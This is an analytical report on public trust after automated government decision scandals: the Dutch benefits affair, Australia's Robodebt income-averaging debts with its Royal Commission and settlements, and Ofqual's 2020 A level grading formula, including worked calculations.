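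An older set of questions, which goes back to 2010, comes closer to measuring trust. Recipients graded how well words such as "reliable", "credible", "transparent" and "strict" described the agency. The grades hardly changed until 2019. Over the next two years, recipients rated the agency as stricter and gave all the favourable words lower grades. These changes had partly reversed by 2022. The agency replaced nearly all the words in 2024, so the series doesn't show whether recipients now find it as reliable as they did in 2019. It kept only "expert", for which recipients' grade rose from 3.20 in 2023 to 3.50 in 2025.

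The survey by the tax authority (Belastingdienst) is another reason to treat the two measures separately. Private taxpayers gave the authority a higher mark in 2025 than in 2024, but their trust score fell from 3.2 to 3.0. The authority shortened the survey's list of statements in 2025, but concluded that this could not explain the whole fall.

In the benefits survey, marks and trust scores have a correlation of 0.58 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one), so each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Trust correlates more strongly with the score for adequate treatment (0.81) than with people's sense that the agency acts against errors and abuse (0.32). That fits Tyler's argument that fair treatment produces trust, but some of the statements used to measure trust are about fair and helpful treatment, which raises the 0.81 correlation.

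### The 2026 evaluation

The finance ministry commissioned *Hoe burgers toeslagen ervaren* (2026), a study of how citizens experienced the benefits system in 2021–2024. The research firm Panteia wrote it with Leiden University and the consultancy Behavior Change Group, combining the benefits agency's survey with a separate monitor of recipients, interviews and focus groups. According to its fourth chapter, satisfaction and trust stayed fairly stable. Citizens' experience had not clearly improved as a result of the reforms, but it had not worsened either, despite the aftermath of the scandal, the pandemic and the energy crisis. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness.

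That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the period starts in 2021, when recipients' marks had already fallen. Marks were stable over the next two years but, according to the study, lower than in earlier years. The study supports the claim that recipients' opinion stopped getting worse after the cabinet's resignation, but it cannot show that the scandal left opinion unharmed. It was also used in a wider evaluation of the benefits system, which the government sent to parliament on 4 December 2026 with its official response, *Beleidsreactie periodieke rapportage Toeslagen* (2026).

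Averages also hide the less favourable views of people who have had to repay benefits. In the last quarter of 2024, the monitor's 1,607 respondents gave the agency's service an average score of 7.0, and 11.9% did not trust its decisions. Among the 156 respondents who had recently had to repay benefits, the average was 6.6 and 17.6% did not trust its decisions. Of this group, 37.5% disagreed that "you know where you stand" with the agency, compared with 20.7% of all respondents. Because the group is small, the gap in trust could partly be due to chance, but Panteia found that it gave lower scores on several questions throughout the period.

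Repayment alone does not necessarily damage trust. People who felt little financial effect were mostly satisfied with how the agency had handled the repayment, while those who felt a large effect were mostly dissatisfied. People whose debts the agency had offset against other payments hardly differed from everyone else. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from large, unexpected repayments, which were also at the centre of the scandal. It doesn't prove that heavy repayments lower trust, since people with unstable incomes may also distrust the agency for other reasons.

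Official records show that objections to the benefits agency's decisions fell from 27,600 in 2021 to 17,000 in 2024. Over the same years, objections about debt collection more than doubled, from 2,693 to 5,602. The agency may have collected more debts in 2024, so this increase is not a measure of distrust, but it shows that the remaining conflict between citizens and the agency is over debt collection.

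### The scandal or the pandemic

The marks fell between 2019 and 2021, a period that included the first year and a half of the pandemic. The pandemic disrupted services, for example by reducing the walk-in sessions where people could have their benefits checked, which could have lowered the marks. It may also have lowered them by souring people on government in general.

Disruption explains the intermediaries' mark better than the recipients'. The intermediaries' mark fell by 0.39 between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic began, and recovered slightly in 2021, while the recipients' mark fell slightly in 2020 and much more in 2021. If the service had become much worse in 2021, the professionals who deal with it regularly should have noticed. There is the same split in the tax authority's survey, where private taxpayers' mark fell by 0.52 between 2019 and 2021, while tax advisers' mark rose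 slightly, from 6.51 to 6.62. This suggests that the public was reacting more to what it heard about the tax authority and the benefits agency than to the service it got from them.

The Netherlands was also under a curfew in early 2021, and general discontent with the government could have lowered the public's marks for every official body. But the I&O poll found somewhat higher trust in ministers in March 2021 than three years before. Ministers were the public face of the pandemic measures, so a general loss of confidence should have appeared there first. The comparison is loose, because the polls used different questions and respondents from the agencies' surveys. Properly separating the effect of the scandal from that of general discontent would take yearly marks for a public body that had no part in the scandal, which rules out the tax authority.

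On balance, the scandal is the better explanation for the 2021 drop, though the pandemic may have contributed. Neither explains why marks fell again in 2023, to 5.92 among private taxpayers, the lowest in the ten years the tax authority reports. Satisfaction with the telephone line also fell sharply that year, so poor service may have played a part.

### The victims

Almost none of this evidence comes from the families who were wronged. About six million households receive benefits, and 43,753 parents have been recognised as victims. If those parents were as likely as anyone else to be surveyed by the agency, the 2025 sample of 873 recipients would have included about six of them. The actual number was probably lower, because many no longer claim benefits now that their children have grown up. Even if all six had given the agency a 1, the average would have fallen by only about 0.04. The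 fall in trust in 2021 therefore happened almost entirely among people whom the agency had not wrongly accused, and the later recovery could have happened without any victim changing their mind.

Victims' actions give some indication of their trust. Parents' preference for a private foundation over the ministry's online desk may reflect distrust, but the children whom the authorities took from their homes have been more direct. According to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026), about 300 of them presented a letter to parliament in the autumn of 2026 asking for their files to be reassessed. They still do not know the exact grounds for their removal. Elianne Zijlstra, a professor at the University of Groningen, says her university has been ready for years to investigate those grounds.

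The dispute is about procedural fairness, because the government has so far not kept its promise to review the files and has not explained to the children the most serious decision the state made about them. Their anger is good evidence that the compensation has not restored their trust. News reports cannot show how many other victims feel the same, because parents who have accepted their award and moved on are less likely to write to parliament or speak to a journalist.

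### Benefits that people do not claim

A loss of trust could also lead people to stop claiming benefits they are entitled to because they fear having to repay them. In 20 interviews with citizens, Panteia found people with this fear, some of whom received benefits but did not dare to spend them. A laboratory simulation of the agency's policy on fines, which also involved Leiden University, produced a similar reaction. Participants felt little anger and considered the fines fair, but they were very afraid of having to repay. Their general view of the agency remained positive, so people can fear the system without distrusting the organisation that runs it.

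Estimates for 2021 put the unclaimed amount at more than €1 billion, in a year when the agency paid out €15.5 billion.

| Benefit, 2021 | Entitled people who did not claim | Share of those entitled | Unclaimed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 595,826 | 11.8% | about €515 million |
| Rent | 173,832 | 11% | about €474 million |
| Child budget (income support for families) | 100,473 | 8% | about €164 million |
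| Childcare | 13,908 | 3.4% | unknown |

Childcare benefit has the lowest share of non-claimants, when it should have the highest if the scandal had frightened many people away. The number of recipients also grew, from 665,000 in 2021 to 710,000 in 2024. But the average childcare benefit was €5,360 in 2021, against €1,146 for healthcare, so parents had much more to lose by not claiming. The figures could also miss frightened parents, because someone who asks a grandmother to look after the children, or gives up work, is no longer entitled to childcare benefit and so does not count as a non-claimant.

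The self-employed, older people, private tenants and couples without children most often leave benefits unclaimed. Fear of having to repay could explain this for the self-employed, whose income is hard to predict, but so could uncertainty about whether they qualify. These estimates cover a single year, so they cannot show whether non-claiming rose after the scandal. Figures for 2022 and 2023 were still being prepared when Panteia published its study.

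In 2025 the agency wrote to more than 200,000 people who might have been entitled to healthcare benefit for 2024, and over 72,000 of them (about 35%) applied. They received €53.7 million in total, an average of €743 per household. Many people had evidently not claimed because they did not know they could, and they were willing to deal with the agency once it approached them. But the letters arrived after the year was over, when applicants could know their income for 2024 and ran little risk of having to repay money later. People who avoid claiming for fear of repayment may have answered these letters but would still hesitate to take a monthly advance.

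The government has since looked into paying healthcare benefit without an application, and sent its study to parliament on 3 December 2026 with *Verkenning ambtshalve toekenning van de zorgtoeslag en Stand van zaken Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). Automatic payment would reach people who do not know about the benefit or find the forms too difficult. If the agency continued to pay advances based on estimated incomes, it would do less for people who fear repayment, because they could still have to pay back money they had never asked for.

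## Australia: the Robodebt income-averaging scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients based on a flat average of their income. It took each person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. The scheme became known as Robodebt, although it used no machine learning and had no input comparable to citizenship in the Dutch risk model. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, roughly $4,000 each.

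### Averaging a year's income

Many welfare recipients must report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government office that pays benefits, because each fortnight's earnings determine that fortnight's payment. The tax office mainly needs the yearly total. To compare the two, the department's computer system divided the yearly total into equal fortnightly amounts, 26 for a full year. If an amount was higher than the person had declared for that fortnight, the system treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated how much benefit to reclaim.

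Suppose a single person without children earned $2,000 a fortnight from July to December 2016, lost the job, and claimed unemployment benefit from January to June 2017 with no other income. The benefit, then called Newstart, was $528.70 a fortnight from September 2016. The first $104 of fortnightly earnings did not affect it. Each dollar between $104 and $254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above $254 reduced it by 60 cents.

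The person earned $26,000 over the tax year, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, the fortnightly benefit falls by $522.60, made up of $75 for the income between $104 and $254 and $447.60 for the $746 above $254.

| January to June 2017 | True income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $522.60 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $528.70 | $6.10 |
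| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,873.10 | $79.30 |

The calculation creates a false debt of $6,793.80, nearly everything the person received. A small rise in the benefit in March 2017 would change the amounts due to the person but not the debt, because the reduction in benefit depends only on income. Early in the scheme, the department also threatened a 10% recovery fee, which would have added $679.

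The example assumes that the tax record did not show when in the year the person worked. Braithwaite (2020), in *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt*, explains that the estimate spread earnings over the working period, which tax records gave with varying accuracy. With the right dates, the estimate would have placed all $26,000 before January and shown no debt. Correct dates did not help people who worked irregular shifts in one casual job all year.

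Averaging could also understate how much a person's benefit should have been reduced. For example, someone might stay on the benefit all year and earn $500 in one fortnight and nothing in the next. The correct reductions are $222.60 and $0. Averaged income is $250 in both fortnights, which gives two reductions of $73, or $146 in total. If officials had offset one fortnight against the other, this honest claimant would have seemed underpaid. The large false debts arose when people earned too much in some fortnights to receive any benefit (above about $1,010 in this example) and little or nothing in others.

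Students often fit that pattern because the tax and academic years don't match. Someone might draw a student payment until November and start full-time work in January of the same tax year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, makes this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He also found that averaging contradicted social security policy going back to the 1980s.

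### Proving a debt wrong

Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's long before Robodebt. When the two differed, officials asked employers for records and checked the figures before pursuing a debt. Averaging did limited harm when it only gave officials a reason to investigate. From mid-2016 the department removed most of that human work and treated the computer's estimate as correct unless the recipient disproved it.

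Recipients could either pay the debt or find the evidence to dispute it themselves. Some notices concerned earnings from seven years earlier, and the employer might have closed since then. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for certain periods they carried no phone number. The department told people to check the tax data and upload payslips and bank statements. Many could not settle the matter at a Centrelink office or by phone, and the short-term staff the department hired to handle the extra demand lacked the knowledge to help.

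The burden of proof matters more here than the error in the formula. If officials had contacted the employer in the example above, they would have learned the dates and closed the file. When the department asked the recipient instead, the false positive became a debt unless that person had kept the right papers. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, argued that the law required Centrelink to prove that a debt existed.

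The department also deducted money from people's current benefits, took their tax refunds and passed cases to private debt collectors before it had settled disputes or knew whether the debts were real. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had $11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017. Many people paid money they did not believe they owed, because they feared the collectors or damage to their credit rating, or could not reach anyone who would correct the mistake.

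The scheme grew fast. Shortly before Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

### Who was hit hardest

The formula used no information about ethnicity, sex or neighbourhood, but it treated people unequally because it suited only those with steady earnings. If someone on a fixed part-time wage declared it correctly, their declarations would have matched the averaged tax record almost exactly. This was not true for casual workers, students and people moving in and out of jobs, who are the people a benefit that follows fortnightly income is meant to serve. An audit comparing error rates between ethnic groups or between men and women could have missed this distributive unfairness.

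The demand for proof also disadvantaged people with no internet access, no fixed address or a mental illness, who were less able to search for old payslips. The inquiry recommended that the agency record anything that limits a person's capacity to deal with such demands, and that vulnerability markers on a file never expire automatically.

Some families link a relative's death to the debt notices. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after getting them. Two of the mothers, Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, took part in the later court case, where the judge thanked them for their fortitude.

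### Four years of warnings

By 2017, tribunal members including Carney had begun to reject averaging as proof of a debt. These decisions had little effect outside the individual cases, because the tribunal did not publish rulings at its first level. The government could have appealed, but that would have led to an open hearing on whether the scheme was lawful. Instead, it accepted the losses and continued to use the method on everyone else.

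A Senate committee concluded in 2017 that the scheme had a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness", though government senators dissented. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also examined the scheme that year. Staff and government lawyers warned that it might be unlawful. Press coverage and the #NotMyDebt campaign had made the scheme notorious by 2017, but it continued for more than two years after that.

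The scheme ended after Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, challenged a client's debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt and the 10% penalty were invalid. It did not defend averaging in a contested trial, although news reports often describe the outcome as a court ruling against Robodebt. That month the government also announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the financial regulator. In 2020 it cancelled the debts and apologised.

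### The Royal Commission

In May 2022 a Senate committee called for a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, in its report *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022). A new Labor government came to power that month, and in August it appointed Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, to lead one. The commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. Its livestreamed hearings had 686,161 viewers, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints Holmes's preface.

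Holmes reported on 7 July 2023. Albanese's statement that day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the judgement that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The report found that the department's income averaging gave inaccurate results and did not follow the method set by law for calculating income. Holmes had expected to learn how the government came to use such an unreliable method, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

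Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, took the scheme to cabinet as a savings measure for the 2015 budget. He gave evidence that officials had told him averaging was established practice, but Holmes rejected this as untrue. She also criticised how ministers had talked about welfare. According to a summary by DFAT, the foreign affairs department, the evidence showed that welfare fraud was minuscule, and Holmes wanted politicians to stop setting taxpayers against welfare recipients.

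The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations. Several would have stopped Robodebt if they had been in force in 2015:

- A proposal for new spending or savings should state whether it needs a change in the law, with any legal advice attached.
- The tribunal's successor should publish first-level decisions that raise significant questions of social security law.
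- The agency should not start or continue recovery while a person is disputing the debt, unless a law expressly allows it.
- The government should restore the six-year limit on going to court over such debts, which parliament had removed in 2016.

The report recommends a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in general, along with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can test them. Publishing the averaging rule might not have helped individual recipients much, but any tax lawyer or social worker could have seen its flaw. The report also recommends that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

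Three years later, parts of this programme were still only proposals. In September 2026 a member of parliament introduced a private member's bill to require transparency, human oversight and a right of review for automated decisions. Wright (2026) reports in *No more Robodebt* that such decisions were spreading in aged care and disability services.

### Refunds and two settlements

Published totals for Robodebt differ because they count different things. The department demanded $1.73 billion. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the department collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. The department later cancelled the uncollected remainder, about $1 billion. News reports that put the scheme's total cost at $2.4 billion appear to include these cancelled debts, which the government had no right to claim.

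Most people who had paid got their money back in late 2020. Lawyers had also brought a class action, a single case on behalf of everyone in the same position, led by Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of more than $14,000. The court approved a settlement in June 2021, and people received payments totalling about $112 million in September 2022. According to *Robodebt class action settlement*, published by Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, the payments resembled the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid. They included nothing specifically for distress. If all 381,000 people had received a share, the average would have been under $300.

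The inquiry showed that officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme, which the claimants had not known when they settled. This led their law firm, Gordon Legal, to appeal against the settlement in September 2024. The government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, plus up to $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million to run the payments. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave people until 6 March 2026 to register or lose their claim, and the court later accepted late registrations until 15 May.

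Justice Jonathan Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment will be about $3,800. Registrants can choose a fixed payment, which Gordon Legal expects to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says payments for those assessed individually will probably not start until mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

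Centrelink may count compensation as income, which can reduce a person's benefits. The government decided to exempt the new payments from the income test, other recovery rules and tax. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, parliament would deal with the social security changes first and with income tax before the end of June 2027.

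### Action against officials

Holmes named six people in a sealed section of the report and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission at first refused to investigate on the grounds that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reported. It later reversed that decision and began an investigation in April 2025. The commission published its findings on 11 March 2026, revealing that the six were Morrison and five officials.

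The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). In 2015 Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet. In 2017 Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. These findings help explain why two checks failed to catch the scheme, since cabinet's advisers and the Ombudsman both relied on what officials told them.

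The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or the other three. This doesn't contradict Holmes's rejection of Morrison's evidence, because the commission examined only whether six people had acted corruptly in particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions during the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. De Somerville called the decision not to press charges "grossly disappointing".

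### Trust in Centrelink and the public service

The main official survey of trust in Australian public services began in March 2019, nearly four years into Robodebt, so it can't be used to compare trust before and after the scheme. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) draws on more than 82,000 responses since then, from over 1,000 people a month. In the year to June 2025, 62% of respondents trusted Australian public services overall, up from 58% a year earlier and equal to the pandemic peak.

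These figures show no collapse in trust after the scheme ended or during the inquiry. Government News' *Trust in public services stable* describes 2024 as the third stable year in a row, and those years include the hearings and the final report. But the overall question covers everything from passports to Medicare, the public health insurer, so a person could think much less of Centrelink without changing their answer.

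YourLifeChoices' *Public service departments you trust the most* reports that Centrelink was the least trusted agency surveyed in 2023, at 63%, compared with 91% for the electoral commission. Robodebt may have contributed, but the ranking alone is not enough to establish this. Satisfaction figures from 2025 suggest that agencies that judge people's circumstances tend to score low even if they did not run Robodebt. Child support had 55% and the disability insurance scheme 56%, both below Centrelink's 65%. The tax office, which supplied the income data for Robodebt, had 77%.

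Centrelink was one of five agencies where trust, satisfaction or both rose by more than five points in 2025. People who said their trust in public services had grown mostly mentioned shorter waits, better websites, clearer communication and helpful staff. These explanations are weak evidence of cause, for the reason Graham and Coppock gave about asking people why or whether they changed their minds, but they resemble the Dutch finding that marks rose along with satisfaction with the telephone line.

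A change in how the Australian Public Service Commission measures trust limits what its survey can show about the inquiry's effect. On its web page *Trust in Australian public services*, the commission tells readers not to compare results from before 2023–24 with later ones. Holmes reported in the first week of that financial year, so any before-and-after comparison would span the change. The change also casts doubt on the commission's claim that trust in 2025 matched the pandemic peak. Comparing trust before and after averaging ended in November 2019 would be little better, because the survey has only eight months of earlier data and the pandemic began a few months later.

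As in the Netherlands, the victims are too few to change average trust much. Centrelink had 8.9 million customers in 2024–25, according to Services Australia's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), and about 450,000 people are thought to have been affected by Robodebt. Even if all of them were still customers and their trust fell by 30 percentage points, overall trust in Centrelink would fall by only 1.5 points. A difference that small could arise by chance between two of the survey's largest yearly Centrelink samples (about 6,000 people).

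Wider measures of trust give conflicting results. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust in Australia's public institutions* reports that 51% of Australians had high or moderately high trust in public institutions in 2025, up from 38% in 2021. The comparison starts two years after averaging ended and spans a change of government, so the rise may reflect relief at new ministers as much as views of services. AAP's *Trust among Australians drops to decade's lowest point* reports a fall in trust, based on an Australian National University poll of more than 3,500 adults in June 2026. The two surveys used different questions at different times, and neither measures trust in the benefits system separately.

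### Evidence from recipients

Studies of recipients have measured distress, which is related to trust but not the same. *Distress amplification* (2023), by the Australian think tank Per Capita, analysed statements by 877 people who had received debt notices. Software scored the wording of each statement from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and most scores fell between 0.001 and 0.01. Nearly half of the respondents described markedly higher stress, and unemployed people's statements were more extreme than those of people in work.

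The study supports the claim that the notices caused serious distress, though near-zero scores are unsurprising when people describe a debt they consider false. The contrast between unemployed and employed recipients is more informative because both groups were writing about the same kind of notice, but it may still reflect the strain of unemployment itself. The think tank also reports as statistically significant that people who received later notices knew less about how to appeal. However, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7.7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The results do not show whether these people trusted Centrelink less afterwards.

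According to evidence to the Senate and press reports, some recipients overestimated their future income to avoid being accused of hiding any, even though this lowered their benefit. This resembles the fear of repayment that Panteia found in the Netherlands. These accounts show that some people expected Centrelink to treat them unfairly, but there are too few to show how common overestimating was.

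Low registration for the new settlement may be another sign of distrust. About 125,000 of the 450,000 people affected registered, fewer than three in ten. The agency that runs Centrelink sent the invitations by post, email, text message or government inbox, and people who had received false debt notices through the same channels had reason to be wary. But people also move house, overlook letters, or decide that a small claim is not worth the effort, and some may not have qualified.

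People who never received a notice may also have formed a view. The Australian Public Service Commission published findings from focus groups in 22 communities, where participants listed past scandals among the things that affect their trust in services. One taxpayer who was not on benefits said that the government treated welfare recipients as problems to get rid of, but that friends and family had found individual staff good. The taxpayer did not mention Robodebt, but the remark shows how a benefits agency's conduct can affect the opinion of someone who has never dealt with it.

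### Braithwaite's argument about trustworthiness

Valerie Braithwaite, a scholar of regulation at the Australian National University, argues that Robodebt failed the test of government integrity. In her account, a government has integrity when its parts work coherently, it pursues a sound purpose by sound means, and it responds to the people it governs. Robodebt failed on each count, and the government persisted with it for years after learning of its faults. Braithwaite thinks this refusal to correct mistakes does more damage than the original incompetence, which the public often forgives.

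People who see such conduct then keep their distance from the state, including parts of it that did nothing wrong. Earlier research by Braithwaite and a colleague found more tax evasion when the tax office took on unpopular jobs such as collecting child support and student loans. A casual worker who fears a false debt might take cash work and not declare it, so Robodebt could reduce tax revenue as well as goodwill.

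Braithwaite argues that Robodebt made the government less trustworthy, drawing on a 2005 survey that asked Australians what a government must do to deserve trust. Treating citizens with respect ranked first, with 86% calling it very important or essential, followed by concern for ordinary people's well-being (85%). The figures were 79% for being accountable and 78% for keeping people informed. Braithwaite uses the 2017 Senate inquiry to argue that Robodebt broke all of the most strongly endorsed norms.

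Braithwaite's article makes a good argument that the agency stopped deserving trust, but it does not show that people stopped trusting it. Comparing an agency's conduct with a standard can show whether it is trustworthy, but finding out whether people trust it requires measuring their attitudes. The 2005 survey came a decade before the scheme, so it can provide the standard but cannot show whether trust later fell. Braithwaite writes that trust "has steadily eroded" but gives no figures. The effect on tax is also a prediction, since the article has no data on whether Robodebt recipients moved into undeclared work.

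The article, accepted in May 2020, also found no sign of remorse in the government, but the government apologised that year and has since paid for refunds, an inquiry and two settlements. By Braithwaite's reasoning, an institution that corrects its errors should lose less trust, so the stable survey figures of 2022–2024 don't refute her argument. They could mean that the harm was small, that the remedies worked, or that the harm was concentrated among too few people to change the average.

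The article cites earlier research in which 10–20% of the population cut themselves off from government influence. Braithwaite worries that this group will grow, but does not expect a general collapse, and acknowledges that Australians cooperated with the government during the pandemic. In the 2025 survey, 12% of respondents said they distrusted public services, but people can distrust a service without avoiding the state, and those who do avoid it are unlikely to answer its questionnaires.

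## England: the exam grades of summer 2020

In March 2020 the British government closed England's schools because of the pandemic and cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator, replaced them with a formula that calculated grades from teachers' rankings of their pupils and each school's past results. Robodebt notices had reached people one at a time over four years, whereas about 275,000 pupils were due to receive A level grades on the same day, 13 August. The government abandoned the calculated grades four days later.

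### Ofqual's case against teachers' grades

Pupils in England take GCSEs at about 16 and usually three A levels at about 18. A level grades run from A* to E, and most university offers depend on them. Because there were no exams to mark, Ofqual asked schools to submit the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, and to rank the pupils within each grade. The education secretary had directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools and keep their distribution close to that of earlier years.

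Ofqual explained its reasons in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report it released with the A level results. The report compares the grades teachers submitted with the previous year's results and with the model's grades.

| A level entries in England at or above each grade | A* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 results | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% | 75.5% |
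| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% | 87.0% |
| Calculated grades, 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 78.0% |

Between 2018 and 2019 the share of entries at A or above changed by one percentage point. Teachers' grades would have raised it by 12.5 points in a year, and pupils are very unlikely to have improved that much. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day.

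Honest teachers could produce this inflation. Suppose ten pupils each have a 70% chance of a B and a 30% chance of a C. A teacher who gives each pupil their most likely grade submits ten Bs, but on average only seven of them would have got a B in the exam. Nobody can know which three would have got Cs, so any correction has to lower the grades of three pupils who may have done nothing to deserve it.

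Ofqual's main argument, however, was about fairness between schools. It had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so a strict school and a generous one could submit different grades for equally good pupils. Pupils would also compete for jobs and course places with people who had taken exams in other years. Earlier research had found that teachers' estimates correlated fairly strongly with pupils' actual grades (between 0.76 and 0.85), although about a third of the estimates were too high. Ofqual concluded that teachers were better at ranking pupils than at grading them. It therefore used the rankings and ignored the grades, except in small classes.

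### How the model graded a class

The model predicted how many of each grade a class would get, then gave them out in rank order. It began with the school's results in the subject over recent years. Next it looked at the GCSE results of this year's class and of the earlier classes, and used national data to predict how pupils with such results usually did in the subject. The difference between the two predictions raised or lowered the school's past record. For each grade the formula was:

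P = c + r(q − p)

Here P is the predicted share of the class at that grade or above, and c is the share of the school's past pupils who reached it. The shares predicted from national data are q for this year's class and p for the earlier ones. The term r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE records the exam boards could find, for this year or for past years, whichever is lower. In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils had got an A*, and the class of 2020 had slightly better GCSEs than earlier classes. The calculation was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%, which gave three A*s to a class of 35.

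In an invented example, a class of 25 is at a school where none of the 75 pupils who took the subject in the past three years got an A*. Every pupil has a GCSE record, so r is 1, and the class is a little stronger than earlier ones.

| Grade or above | Past pupils | Adjustment for GCSEs | Prediction | Pupils, by the model | Pupils, by their teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1 | 1% | 0 | 2 |
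| A | 8% | +4 | 12% | 3 | 5 |
| B | 28% | +8 | 36% | 9 | 12 |
| C | 64% | +8 | 72% | 18 | 20 |
| D | 88% | +4 | 92% | 23 | 24 |
| E | 100% | 0 | 100% | 25 | 25 |

The three pupils their teachers ranked highest get an A, the next six get a B, and so on down the list. Ten of the 25 pupils end up one grade below their teachers' judgement, and none end up above it.

An outstanding pupil in this class has little chance of an A*. Each pupil is 4% of the class, and the model awards an A* only if the predicted share of A*s is at least half that, or 2%. In the national data Ofqual used as an illustration, 36% of pupils from the top tenth at GCSE got an A* in the subject. If the rest of the class resembles earlier ones, one such pupil raises the predicted share by about 1.4 points, too little for an A*. A second would raise it to nearly 3%, and the class would get one A*, which would go to the pupil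 the teachers had ranked first.

Grades could still change in the last step. The exam boards turned each pupil's position into a notional mark, then moved the national boundary for each grade until the subject's results were close to a national prediction. The best pupil in the invented class would have had 591 marks on a scale where an A* nominally started at 600, so lowering that boundary by nine marks would have given the pupil an A*.

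Since the formula largely fixed the grades available to a class, one pupil could usually get a higher grade only if another got a lower one. Some people worried that schools would put private candidates, who sit exams at a school that has not taught them, at the bottom of the ranking to protect their own pupils. Ofqual therefore left private candidates out of the calculation and graded them afterwards by their place in the ranking, so one ranked between two pupils with a C also got a C.

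Past results are a poor guide to how a very small class will do, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured class size with an average of the 2020 entry and the school's past entries, weighted towards the smaller number. Below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone set the grades. In between, Ofqual combined the two, giving them equal weight at 10. Ofqual expected this to favour small classes because teachers' grades were generous. It considered lowering grades elsewhere to cancel out the advantage, but decided not to disadvantage pupils in larger classes.

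### Who lost and who gained

The model lowered 39.1% of A level grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teachers' judgement. But some pupils' university places depended on that one grade, and about 25,000 grades fell by two or more.

Independent (fee-paying) schools saw the largest rise in top grades among the main types of school.

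| Share of A level entries at A or above | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Change, 2019–2020 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies (state schools outside council control) | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

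In relative terms, however, top grades rose by about a tenth at both independent schools and comprehensives. The colleges did worst on both measures and were still below their 2018 level.

The exception for small classes is the most likely explanation. Independent schools tend to have small classes, while colleges often teach popular subjects to large groups. At 72% of the schools that entered pupils for Latin, classes were small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of results at A or above was almost 20 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In psychology, 8% of schools had classes that small, and the share was half a point above the prediction. The exception also produced some odd individual results. Further maths is a harder course than maths and is usually taught in small groups. Among pupils who took both, the proportion who got a higher grade in further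 maths than in maths rose from 0.2% in 2019 to 3.1% in 2020.

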